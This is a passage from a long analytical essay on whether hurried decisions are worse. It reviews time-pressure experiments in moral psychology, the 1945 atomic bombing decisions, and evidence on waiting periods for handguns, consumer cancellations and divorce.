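The most influential theory of how speed affects moral judgement is the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, effortless kind and a slow, effortful kind. Greene applied it to dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In one, a bystander can save five people by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one, and most people approve. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people disapprove. Greene argues that the idea of pushing someone provokes a quick emotional refusal, which people can override only by thinking slowly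 and counting the lives. If he is right, people in a hurry should refuse more often to sacrifice one person to save several.

Greene and colleagues (2008) first tested this with distraction instead of hurry, giving 82 students dilemmas like the footbridge case. A stream of digits ran across the screen, and under "load" the students had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared, according to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of the theory. The distracted students took longer to approve of the sacrifice, as the theory predicted, but they approved of it just as often.

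Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig (2011) varied how quickly students answered moral dilemmas. In one experiment, 67 students had either a short time limit or a forced delay, and in another, 80 students were told either to answer quickly or to deliberate. The hurried students more often refused to sacrifice one person to save others, but only in dilemmas where the sacrifice meant using an innocent person in a particularly brutal way.

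*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög et al., 2016) reports a much larger experiment that found no such effect. About 1,100 people answered dilemmas either under time pressure or after a delay. The hurried group chose to save the larger number of people 48.6% of the time, and the delayed group 45.3%. Chance could easily produce this difference, and it is in the opposite direction from the one Greene predicted.

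*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants in total. The studies used time limits, distraction, tiredness or instructions to change how much people deliberated. Deliberation raised approval of the sacrifice by 0.06 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. On a question that splits people evenly, that would change the answers of two or three people in a hundred. Small studies that contradicted the theory seem to be missing from the published record, and when Rehren corrected for this, the effect disappeared or reversed. Almost half the studies did not check whether their method had changed how much people deliberated, so some of the methods may not have worked.

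### Do people correct their first answers?

In Greene's original theory, slow thinking corrects fast thinking. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this in *The intuitive greater good* (2019) by having participants answer each dilemma twice, first under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, and then with as much time as they wanted. Most of those who chose to save the larger number of people in their second answer had already done so in their first. Either they had no emotional refusal to correct, or they had overcome it within seconds.

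*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) makes the objection more general. De Neys rejects the assumption, common in research on logic, cooperation and morality, that only slow thinking can produce certain answers. Greene accepted much of this in his reply, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), writing that the dual-process theory "gets much right, but needs revision". He agrees that the dilemmas don't set a fast answer against a slow one, but he still thinks that two distinct processes produce the conflict. His best evidence comes from people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who approve unusually often of sacrificing one person to save several.

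Both men now accept that people's first and second answers usually agree, which matters more for premise 4 than their dispute about brain processes. If so, another minute of solitary thought rarely changes what people decide, and the case against hurry is weaker when hurrying saves only a minute. There is also little reason to expect much from a short pause, such as one built into an AI tool, unless it introduces something the person had not considered.

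However, people may repeat their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves, so asking the same person twice could make judgement look more stable than it is.

### Sharing money

The first famous finding about hurried decisions with money was evidence against premise 4. In 2012 David Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak had anonymous groups of four play a game in which each player could keep some money or contribute it to a common project that benefited the whole group. Players who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than players who had to wait. Rand and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish.

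For *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in 21 studies, fixing the methods and analysis in advance. The table gives the difference in contributions between hurried and delayed players, in percentage points.

| Players included | Original study | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | +15.3 | +10.4 |

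About 66% of the players in the hurried condition missed the deadline, and leaving them out creates a misleading comparison. Suppose half of all players contribute everything and half contribute nothing, however long they have. The average contribution is then 50%. Suppose also that half the generous players answer in time but only a fifth of the selfish ones do. Among those who meet the deadline, the average is 71%, so hurry appears to have added 21 points although it changed nobody's decision. (The numbers are invented, but they give about the same share of missed deadlines as the real experiments.)

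Rand's reviews of the wider literature still found that intuition made people more cooperative. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) examined 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants and found a smaller effect, with no clear effect left once they excluded six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion. The evidence that reflection makes people either selfish or generous is therefore weak.

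### Cheating

Shaul Shalvi and colleagues (2012) paid people according to what they reported of a private die roll, much as in the experiments on delegating to AI. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but a group that reported too many fives and sixes must have included some. In two experiments with 72 people each, those under time pressure (eight seconds to report, in one experiment) reported higher numbers. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people are tempted to lie at first and need time to resist.

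Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) questioned this in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, where they argued that the honest answer can be the quick one. Shalvi's group replied in *Honesty requires time* that the critics had changed too much of the design for a fair comparison. In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) repeated the second of the two original experiments as closely as they could, once with 428 people and once with 297. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either study. The larger study's results were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one.

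Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019) proposed that the effect of intuition on lying depends on who is harmed. Pooling earlier studies, they found that people who relied on intuition lied more when the lie harmed something abstract, such as a research budget, but not when it harmed another person. When the victim was abstract, the odds of lying rose by nearly half, which would raise the number of liars in a hundred from 30 to about 38.

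Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested this idea on 764 people in China. About 27% of the hurried participants cheated, compared with 25% of the others, and the type of victim did not change the effect of hurry. Unexpectedly, people cheated more when the money came from another participant. Cheng and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated the task as a contest.

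But their hurried participants took 10.4 seconds on average, and those with unlimited time took 14.1. A difference of less than four seconds can't tell us much about reflection. The details of the task also seem to matter. In *Color me Honest! Time Pressure and (Dis-)Honest Behavior*, Hausladen and Nikolaychuk (2024) found that time pressure increased dishonesty among their 229 participants only when they used an ordinary die, not one with coloured sides.

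*The science of honesty*, a 2025 review by Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, warns that most of these experiments study people acting alone with no risk of punishment. An official who cheats, by contrast, usually has colleagues who know and superiors who may find out.

### When is a different answer a worse one?

Even if hurry reliably changed people's answers to trolley dilemmas, the new answers would not necessarily be worse. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person would welcome more refusals to push the man off the footbridge, while a utilitarian would regret them. Researchers can count mistakes in a logic puzzle because they know the solution. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, argues that psychologists have treated moral dilemmas as if they also had known solutions, by assuming that slow answers are correct by definition.

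Helping and cheating are easier to judge, because nearly everyone thinks that it is better to help a sick stranger than to ignore him and that it is wrong to lie for a dollar. But important public decisions are often more like the dilemmas than the die game. People with firm, opposing views on federal support for diversity programmes would judge the cancellation of the humanities grants differently, so a fair test of premise 4 needs measures that don't assume either side is right.

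One such measure is consistency. If the order in which people read two cases changes their verdicts, something irrelevant has influenced them, whichever verdict is correct. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) tested this on professional philosophers and other academics, in the largest study that Rehren included. The order and wording of the cases influenced both groups, and making them wait and telling them to consider other ways of describing the cases did not reduce the influence. This is evidence against premise 4, at least for short delays. However, consistency is a limited measure, because people can be consistent in applying a bigoted view.

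Researchers can also ask whether a hurried action still serves its usual purpose. Punishment, for example, can't encourage cooperation if it falls on people at random. In the experiments in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), pairs of people could cooperate or let each other down, and then pay to punish their partner. Under time pressure, cooperative players less often punished a partner who had let them down. People also punished cooperative partners more often and became more inclined to punish regardless of what the partner had done. The benefit of reflection depended partly on what people reflected on. In a later experiment, deliberating about self-interest made people less willing to punish those who had let them down than deliberating about fairness did.

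The experiment with the seminarians suggests also measuring whether people notice the person who may be harmed. A researcher can record this without deciding how much that person's interests should count. The measure is also easy to apply to real decisions. For example, minutes and emails can show whether, before officials cancelled the grants, anyone mentioned the scholars who would lose their fellowships.

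The measure suggested earlier for premise 2, asking people later whether they still stand by a choice, would work here too. Bago and De Neys's second answers are a very short version of it. This measure avoids imposing the researcher's morality, but people like to justify what they have already done, and those who suffered from the choice may judge it differently.

### From seconds to weeks

The main limit of all these experiments is their timescale. They compare a few seconds with a few more seconds, or at most with a few minutes. The Bun rewrite took eleven days, and the Transportation Department wanted to draft rules in thirty, so the experimental results may not apply to cases like these.

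Longer periods also allow different kinds of reflection. Over several weeks, a decision-maker can discover that a fact was wrong, hear from the people affected, or have a colleague object. A participant in a trolley experiment already has all the facts and cannot consult anyone, including the people affected. When extra seconds make no difference in the laboratory, this shows only that thinking alone about fixed facts for slightly longer changes people's judgements little.

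The approvals of Lavender's targets, which reportedly took about 20 seconds each, are the decisions closest in speed to those in laboratory studies. But the worst danger was probably that an officer had no time to find out whether the man was a militant. Trolley dilemmas can't measure that danger, because participants are told who is on the tracks.

There is little evidence on longer intervals, apart from studies of legal waiting periods. Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. A single answer is a somewhat unreliable guide to what a person thinks, so asking again on another day may be worthwhile. But nobody in the study was hurried, and the researchers could not tell whether later answers were better.

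Groups also need time for members to share what each of them knows. Janice Kelly and Steven Karau (1999) gave small groups a business decision with a correct answer and put some of them under time pressure. This made some groups decide worse and others better, depending on what their members had favoured at the start. A deadline could likewise lead a cabinet or company board to adopt the view most members already held, which is harmless if that view is right. But the experiment lasted less than an afternoon and did not involve a moral question.

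After 2002, a surge of immigration cases reached two of the American federal appeals courts. Bert Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found that these courts then overturned fewer lower-court rulings in civil cases unrelated to immigration. The judges seem to have coped with the extra work by deferring more to the lower courts, much like the busy patent examiners Naito describes. Unlike the laboratory studies, Huang's covers experienced people making real decisions over several years. It is still only moderate evidence for premise 4, because closer scrutiny might also have led the judges to overturn some correct rulings.

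## The atomic bomb decisions of 1945

The American decisions to use atomic bombs on Japan took months, and the officials who made them left detailed records. These decisions therefore give a better idea of what a longer delay can do than laboratory experiments on haste, which last seconds or minutes. William Burr collected many of the records, with notes on how historians read them, in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

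| Date in 1945 | Who deliberated | Main question | Time | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | President Truman, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General Leslie Groves | What the bomb project was | 45 minutes at most | Scientists |
| 31 May and 1 June | Interim Committee, with Stimson presiding | Post-war control, secrecy, use against Japan | 5¼ hours on the first day | Specialists on Japan |
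| 4 to 11 June | James Franck and six other Chicago scientists | Whether to attack without warning | One week | Officials |
| By 16 June | Four senior scientists | Demonstration or military use | Days | Franck's group |
| 22 to 25 July | Groves, Stimson, senior generals | Wording of the strike order | Three days | Critics of a surprise attack |
| 6 to 9 August | Officers in the Pacific | Weather and choice of city | Three days | Truman |
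| 10 August | Truman and his cabinet | Whether to continue | One day | |

### Advice before the test

Truman became president on 12 April, when the bomb was nearly finished. By the end of 1944 the military had already chosen possible targets and trained a bomber squadron, according to a U.S. Army history. Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, brought Truman a 23-page report that included the sentence "The target is and was always expected to be Japan." Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), doubts that anyone could have taken in so much new material at one short meeting.

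According to the Nuclear Museum, the Interim Committee's official task was to study wartime controls, publicity, and post-war research and legislation. The task did not include deciding whether to use the bomb at all. Committee members did discuss demonstrating it to the Japanese first, but Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* places that discussion at lunch on 31 May, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence later recalled that it took perhaps ten minutes. The members feared that the bomb might fail, or that the Japanese might bring American prisoners to the site.

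The committee agreed not to "concentrate on a civilian area", according to minutes reprinted by Contrapunk (2015). It also agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The historian Barton Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the families in those houses would die too. The next day the committee met executives of the companies that had built the project's plants. It advised Stimson to attack without warning.

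Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, told his staff about these discussions on 2 June, and Franck's group began work two days later. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The group argued mainly that a nuclear arms race would begin as soon as the world knew of the bomb, and that a surprise attack would make it hard for the United States to get other countries to agree to international control.

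Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that these doubts arose in Chicago because the laboratory had finished its main task. Its scientists therefore had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos, who were still building the bomb. This is some evidence that free time encourages reflection, although Chicago also had Leo Szilard, a physicist who would probably have objected wherever he worked.

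Five days later, Lawrence, Compton, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi gave the government the opposite advice. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945, Atomic Archive), they recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and they wrote that scientists had no special competence in political or military questions. On 21 June the Interim Committee repeated its earlier advice.

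One member, Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, then changed his mind. He wrote on 27 June that the United States should give Japan a preliminary warning, citing its position as a "great humanitarian nation". In July, about 68 of the project's scientists signed a petition by Szilard that questioned the use of the bomb without ruling it out. Groves's office held the petition until 1 August, and Truman never saw it.

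### An order that stayed in force

The first test, code-named Trinity, succeeded in New Mexico on 16 July. Truman was in Potsdam, Germany, to meet Churchill and Stalin. Senior air force officers wanted written authority before they dropped the new weapon on a city, so Groves drafted an order. Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it, and General Thomas Handy signed it on 25 July. The Allies did not issue the Potsdam Declaration, their final demand for Japan's surrender, until the next day.

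The order reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945) directed the air force to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. It continued, "Additional bombs will be delivered on the above targets as soon as made ready". Willamette University's *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945) states that Truman approved the text, but Groves later said that the president never issued a formal paper of his own. Truman may well have agreed to the order without signing anything.

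This was a standing order, so once Handy had signed it, the air force needed no new decision from Washington to drop a second bomb or a third. The timing would depend on bomb production and the weather, and the attacks would continue unless someone intervened. A standing order saves time when each case is like the last, but new information doesn't lead to a new decision unless somebody asks for one. The air force could continue under the same order even though, in the two weeks after 25 July, the Japanese prime minister dismissed the Potsdam Declaration, the first bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan.

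Officers could still ask questions. On 31 July General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the bombers, reported that Hiroshima seemed to be the only target city without a camp for Allied prisoners, according to a telegram published by IEER (2015), an American research institute. Officials in Washington replied that he should give Hiroshima priority if he trusted the information. Nobody sent a similar telegram about the city's Japanese residents. About a dozen captured American airmen were in Hiroshima and died as a result of the bombing.

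The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed at least 70,000 people immediately. Officers on the Pacific island of Tinian had planned the second attack for 11 August but moved it up to 9 August because they expected bad weather. When the crew could not see Kokura, the primary target, they flew on to Nagasaki, where the bomb killed at least 39,000 people immediately. Nagasaki had been added to the target list late and does not appear in a 24 July draft of the attack order published by the National Security Archive (1945).

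Japan's government had barely begun to respond to the first bomb when the second fell on 9 August. The army wanted to find out what had happened in Hiroshima before deciding anything, and the foreign minister and prime minister had arranged for the Supreme War Council to meet that same day.

On 10 August Groves told Marshall that another bomb would be ready to drop in about a week, sooner than planned. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it on Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman had said the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he disliked killing "all those kids".

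From then on, there would be no further attack unless someone decided to launch one. But a British embassy telegram, described in Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017), shows that Truman was still considering a third bomb on 14 August, a few hours before he learned that Japan had surrendered.

### What Truman decided

Historians disagree about whether there was a single decision to use the bomb. Richard Frank sees a considered choice to end the war. In his view, American officials knew that Japan was not close to surrendering. In messages that American codebreakers read in July, Japan's foreign minister rejected unconditional surrender, and officials believed that Japan's army would accept peace only on terms that let it rise again. They were also growing doubtful about the invasion planned for November, because Japan was moving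 so many troops to the landing area.

Bernstein agrees that Truman wanted to end the war quickly but thinks he never questioned whether to use the bomb. The project had been building a weapon to be used, and each new official took that for granted. Another historian, Robert Norris, calls Truman's part "a decision not to override previous plans". The documents fit this view well. They contain long discussions of targets and warnings, but no meeting at which officials started by asking whether to use the bomb at all.

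Gar Alperovitz argues that Truman did make a choice, partly for diplomatic reasons. He thinks Truman's advisers knew that Japan would probably surrender if the United States promised to keep the emperor and the Soviet Union entered the war, but preferred the bomb because it would also strengthen the United States against Moscow. In May, Stimson wondered in his diary whether the bomb would be ready when Truman met Stalin in July. If it was, he believed it would be the "master card" of American diplomacy. Truman told a former ambassador that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin until July, after the test.

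Such remarks show that officials were thinking about the Soviet Union, but not that they expected Japan to surrender without the bomb. Frank, Bernstein and Tsuyoshi Hasegawa all conclude from the intercepted messages that Japan was still far from ready to surrender at the start of August. Bernstein regards any influence over the Soviets as a bonus rather than the reason for the attack.

Wellerstein thinks Truman misunderstood what he was approving. On 24 July, Truman agreed with Stimson that the bomb should not fall on Kyoto, the old capital. The next day he wrote in his diary that the weapon would hit "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not women and children. Wellerstein, unlike most scholars, takes this at face value. He thinks Truman believed that sparing Kyoto meant choosing a military target instead of a city. Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* reports two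 of his other arguments. Stimson's notes never mention telling Truman that civilians would die, and a sample announcement of the attack named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base".

Truman may also have misunderstood the timetable. A telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July gave about 6 August as the date the first bomb "of tested type" would be ready, and about 24 August for the second. It left out the untested uranium bomb, which was ready at nearly the same time as the first. Truman could easily have expected more than two weeks between attacks, but the actual gap was three days.

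There is also evidence against Wellerstein's theory. On 6 June Stimson gave Truman a summary of the Interim Committee's advice, which should have included the workers' houses, and told him of his own doubts about bombing cities. Bernstein and Frank allow that Truman may simply have deceived himself. But the theory helps to explain why Truman's diary for 25 July names only soldiers and sailors as targets, when two weeks later he was talking about children.

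### Secrecy, authority and hatred

The people in charge of the first atomic bomb had time for moral reflection, but most of their meetings were about other things. Execution was slow, because the project needed about three years to make a bomb. Truman learned about the project in detail more than 14 weeks before Hiroshima, and Stimson had the Franck Report nearly eight weeks before the bombing.

Secrecy was a larger obstacle to moral reflection than lack of time. Congress could not debate a weapon that hardly any of its members knew about, and the Chicago scientists could not ask outsiders for advice. Stimson's committee included no one who would speak for the Japanese civilians near the war plants. More weeks of discussion among the same few people would not have brought in these views.

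Whether one person's doubts could change the plan also depended on that person's authority. Szilard needed Groves's organisation to pass on his petition, but Stimson could go directly to the president. Stimson got Kyoto removed from the target list over objections from Groves, who was still complaining about "interference" in the 1960s. However, Nagasaki took Kyoto's place on the list.

By 1945 many Americans had stopped thinking of bombing cities as a moral question. In March, incendiary bombs had killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. In one diary entry, Truman called the Japanese "savages, ruthless, merciless and fanatic" and promised to spare women and children. According to History News Network (2015), Marshall is the only high official whose doubts about using the bomb on cities survive in records from before Hiroshima. Stimson's remarks to Truman in June suggest that this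 claim is slightly too strong, but neither man asked the president to cancel the attack.

Truman had much less time to reflect after Hiroshima. On 8 August he learned how badly the bomb had damaged the city, and the next one fell within a day. Nagasaki is therefore a much better example of a pace mismatch than Hiroshima, and the standing order helped create that mismatch.

### The price of waiting

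Withholding the bomb would not have stopped the war. OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, notes that the air force planned to destroy all of Japan's major cities by 1 January 1946 in any case. *Wednesday, August 1, 1945* recounts that newspapers reported that day that about 800 bombers had dropped 6,000 tons of incendiaries, mostly on four smaller cities. People were also dying from hunger, forced labour and fighting across Japanese-occupied Asia. The historian Robert Newman put war deaths at more than 250,000 a month, and more cautious estimates start at around 100,000.

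At those rates, another 100,000 to 250,000 people would have died if Japan had surrendered a month later. Frank estimates that the two atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people. Waiting a month could therefore have led to as many deaths as the bombs caused, many of them among Chinese and other victims of the Japanese occupation. Anyone proposing another month to think has to count these deaths as well.

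Delaying the bomb by a month would not necessarily have delayed surrender by a month. Stalin had told Truman in July that he would enter the war by mid-August, and Truman wrote in his diary, "Fini Japs when that comes about". Hasegawa thinks the Soviet invasion did more than the bombs to change Japan's policy. If so, waiting until late August to use the bombs might have delayed surrender only slightly. Frank calls the invasion "significant but not decisive". On his view, each week without the bomb would probably have added most of a week to the war.

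The American government's Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. ZNetwork, a left-wing site, cites this as proof that the bombings were unnecessary. Historians have since questioned whether the Survey's interviews with Japanese leaders support such a confident claim. Even if the Survey was right, a war that lasted until December would have killed several hundred thousand more people.

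If a pause after Hiroshima had prolonged the war by five days, roughly 17,000 to 42,000 people would have died at the rates above, compared with at least 39,000 who died immediately in Nagasaki. The pause would have given Japan's leaders time to investigate the first bomb and react to the Soviet attack. Bernstein and Martin Sherwin think leaders in Washington could have avoided the bombing of Nagasaki if they had kept control of the second bomb. Robert Maddox thinks Japan's hardliners would have explained away a single explosion. Even after Nagasaki, the cabinet was so divided that the emperor had to intervene.

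### Would longer reflection have changed the outcome?

More time alone would probably not have saved Hiroshima. The Interim Committee received a written case against a surprise attack and still repeated its earlier advice ten days later. Bard changed his mind after four weeks, but he had little influence and asked only for a warning.

Nagasaki might still have been bombed even if the air force had needed a new order from Truman. He heard about the destruction of Hiroshima on 8 August without stopping anything, and on the evening of 9 August he promised in a radio broadcast that the United States would go on using the bomb. He stopped the attacks on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, apparently out of horror at the deaths. But Japan's first offer to surrender arrived that same day, which gave him a strong military reason to stop, and nobody can tell how much his concern for children would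 have achieved without it.

If Wellerstein is right, accurate information might have mattered more than extra weeks to deliberate. Someone could have told Truman in a few minutes that most of the people in the target cities were civilians and that the second bomb might follow within days. A rule requiring fresh approval for each bomb would have created an occasion to tell him, though his advisers would still have had to describe the target honestly.

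People still disagree about whether a different decision would have been better. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill civilians deliberately can condemn both attacks without knowing when Japan would otherwise have surrendered, but judging the attacks by the number of lives lost requires that date, and the documents don't settle it. The case therefore gives only limited support to premise 4, that choices made without reflection are worse on average. It better supports the narrower point that officials spent months preparing to use the bomb and hardly any time asking whether they should.

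### American opinion since 1945

Gallup found in August 1945 that 85% of Americans approved of using the atomic bomb and 10% disapproved. In a Roper poll that *Fortune* published that December, 23% said the United States should have quickly used many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender, 14% would have preferred a demonstration first, and 5% said it should not have used any. Given these views, a public debate before Hiroshima might well have led to the same decision.

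Support has fallen far since then. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center (2025) found that 35% of Americans thought the bombings were justified, 31% thought they were not, and a third were unsure. In 2015 Pew had found 56% and 34%. But *New Poll Finds More Americans Question Atomic Bombings of 1945* quotes Pew's explanation that the 2015 survey did not offer "not sure" as an answer. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who considered the bombings justified fell from 62% to 53%, a much smaller drop than the headline figures suggest. The same calculation gives 89% for 1945, although Gallup asked about approval rather than justification.

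Younger Americans are more critical of the bombings. Among those aged 30 to 49, 34% said the bombings were unjustified and 29% said they were justified, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Americans still justify Hiroshima/Nagaski bombings* (2025). Very few people who answered polls in 1945 were still alive in 2025, so much of the change must come from new generations rather than from people changing their minds. Later generations know more about radiation and the arms race, but they never had to worry about a relative who might take part in the invasion of Japan.

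Truman defended the bombings in public for the rest of his life but was less comfortable with them in private. For a dinner with journalists in December 1945, he drafted a speech that described the bomb as a force for "the wholesale slaughter of human beings". The speech also repeated the argument that the bomb had saved lives. He sent a copy to his aide Charlie Ross, signed "in fear and trembling, Harry Truman".

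## Waiting periods for people and for the agents that act for them

When Truman stopped the atomic bombing, he changed the default so that any further attack needed a new decision. Some laws similarly change the default for ordinary people, by making them wait before they can own a gun or end a marriage, or by letting them cancel a purchase after making it. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these cooling-off periods, which usually last days or weeks.

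### How a delay can change a decision

A delay may work because a state such as rage or excitement passes before the person can act on it. It may also give people time to learn something new, such as that the same goods are available elsewhere at half the price. Or it may deter people because coming back a week later takes effort. Deterrence works without any reflection, and it stops good decisions as well as bad ones.

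How long a waiting period must be depends on how quickly the impulse fades. Suppose the number of people who still feel an impulse halves each day. A two-day wait then outlasts the impulse in 75% of people, and a seven-day wait in 99%. If the number takes a month to halve, a seven-day wait outlasts the impulse in only 15%. A short wait can therefore keep many people from acting in anger, but it does little to stop someone with a settled wish.

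A waiting period before an act prevents harm while it lasts, and someone who changes their mind doesn't have to do anything. A right to withdraw afterwards doesn't delay people with an urgent need, but those who regret their decision must realize this in time and act to reverse it. It also works only if the effects can be undone, which is true of buying a coat but not of shooting someone.

### Handgun waiting periods

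In some American states, the buyer of a handgun has to wait before taking it home, typically two to seven days. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compares changes in gun deaths in states that changed these laws between 1970 and 2014 with changes in other states. It also looks separately at 19 states that had to introduce a five-day wait under the federal Brady Act from 1994 to 1998. Because those states had not chosen the change, something else about them is less likely to explain the result. But the Act also required background checks, and the researchers could separate the two effects only statistically.

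Four later studies used other methods. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law from their fifth year in force. Arnold and Priestley (2025), whose results appear in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, examined whether it matters how close people live to a state without a waiting period. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) used county death records from 1959 to 2019 in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* Powell (2026) studied Wisconsin, which repealed its 48-hour waiting period in 2015, in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*.

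| Study | Effect on gun suicides | Effect on gun homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, all changes | −7% to −11% | −17% |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act only | −6% | −17% |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | −2% (between −9% and +6%) | −1% (between −13% and +14%) |
| Arnold and Priestley | −5% | |
| Hadah and colleagues | −12% | |
| Powell, effect of repeal | +30% (handguns only) | |

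All the suicide estimates are in the same direction, but several are shaky. Luca and colleagues' result did not hold up when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. Wisconsin had so many handgun suicides that Powell could not match it well with other states, so about 90% of his estimate comes from indirect comparisons.

Hadah and colleagues report inconsistent figures. They estimate that waits prevent 0.92 gun suicides per 100,000 people overall but 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, who are most of the population. They also found that after states repealed their waits, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6% and gun suicides by only 4.5%, which suggests that something besides the gun laws was changing. An earlier version, Compta and Hadah (2025), found no statistically significant fall for the population as a whole.

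RAND (2026), an American research organisation, reviewed 207 studies for the latest edition of its report on gun laws. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), RAND rates the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as moderate, and the evidence on gun homicides as limited. Waiting periods therefore probably prevent some suicides, but it is hard to say how many. This gives some support to premise 4, that unreflective choices are worse. People often disagree about which choices are better, but nearly everyone wants fewer people to kill themselves in a passing crisis.

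A waiting period doesn't stop everyone. STAT (2020) reported on a Californian study of about 1,200 gun owners who killed themselves with a handgun. Roughly one in seven did so within a month of buying it, although California makes buyers wait ten days. People can also avoid a wait by buying elsewhere. Arnold and Priestley found the largest effects in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period.

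The main objection to waiting periods for guns is that some buyers need a gun quickly to protect themselves. In *Ortega v. Lujan Grisham* (2025), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against New Mexico's seven-day wait and criticized the law for making no exception for buyers in personal danger. A lower court ruled against the law in August 2026, according to AccurateShooter's *New Mexico Gun Waiting Period Law Struck Down* (2026).

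*Waiting Periods*, a summary by the gun control group Giffords, cites a 2026 study of nearly a million first-time buyers in California. No homicides occurred among them or the people they lived with during the ten-day wait. At a homicide rate of about five per 100,000 a year, only one or two people in a million would be killed in any ten days, so zero is not very surprising. The study does suggest that few buyers face a threat so urgent that waiting days for a gun would get them killed. For such cases, Minnesota lets a police chief or sheriff shorten its 30-day wait if someone's life is in danger.

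### Rights to cancel a purchase

The US Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule gives people three days to cancel certain sales, mainly those made in their homes. It does not cover purchases made entirely online. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, and since June 2026 online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on their sites. Exceptions include goods made to order and hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

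Few buyers seem to use the American right to cancel. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) surveyed businesses that have to offer it. Only five businesses said they lost more than 10% of their customers to cancellations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014). Of the sellers who gave only written notice of the right, 53% said no buyer had ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers in person.

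Interviewed for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggested that sellers may treat people better because buyers can cancel, or that the right may do no good. He also said that many buyers realise too late that they want to get out. A three-day right to cancel doesn't help an owner whose roof starts leaking in the second month, however carefully the owner thought during those three days.

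People may also stick with a choice just because they have made it. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, the Australian researcher Paul Harrison reports that people who were free to change their minds kept their first choice even when the alternative was better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. When buyers have to opt in, the sale lapses if they don't reply, instead of standing as it would under a right to cancel.

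Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, a review for an Australian state government, noted that buyers rarely use their right to cancel when a sale takes a long time from first enquiry to signature, presumably because they have already had their second thoughts. If an AI agent shortens that time, the right may become more useful than its rare use suggests.

### Divorce in China

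Since January 2021, Chinese couples who agree to divorce have had to wait 30 days after applying. Either spouse can withdraw the application during that time. The couple must then collect the divorce certificate together within another 30 days, or the authorities treat the application as withdrawn, according to Caixin Global's *Cooling off periods for divorcing couples could put abuse victims in danger* (2020).

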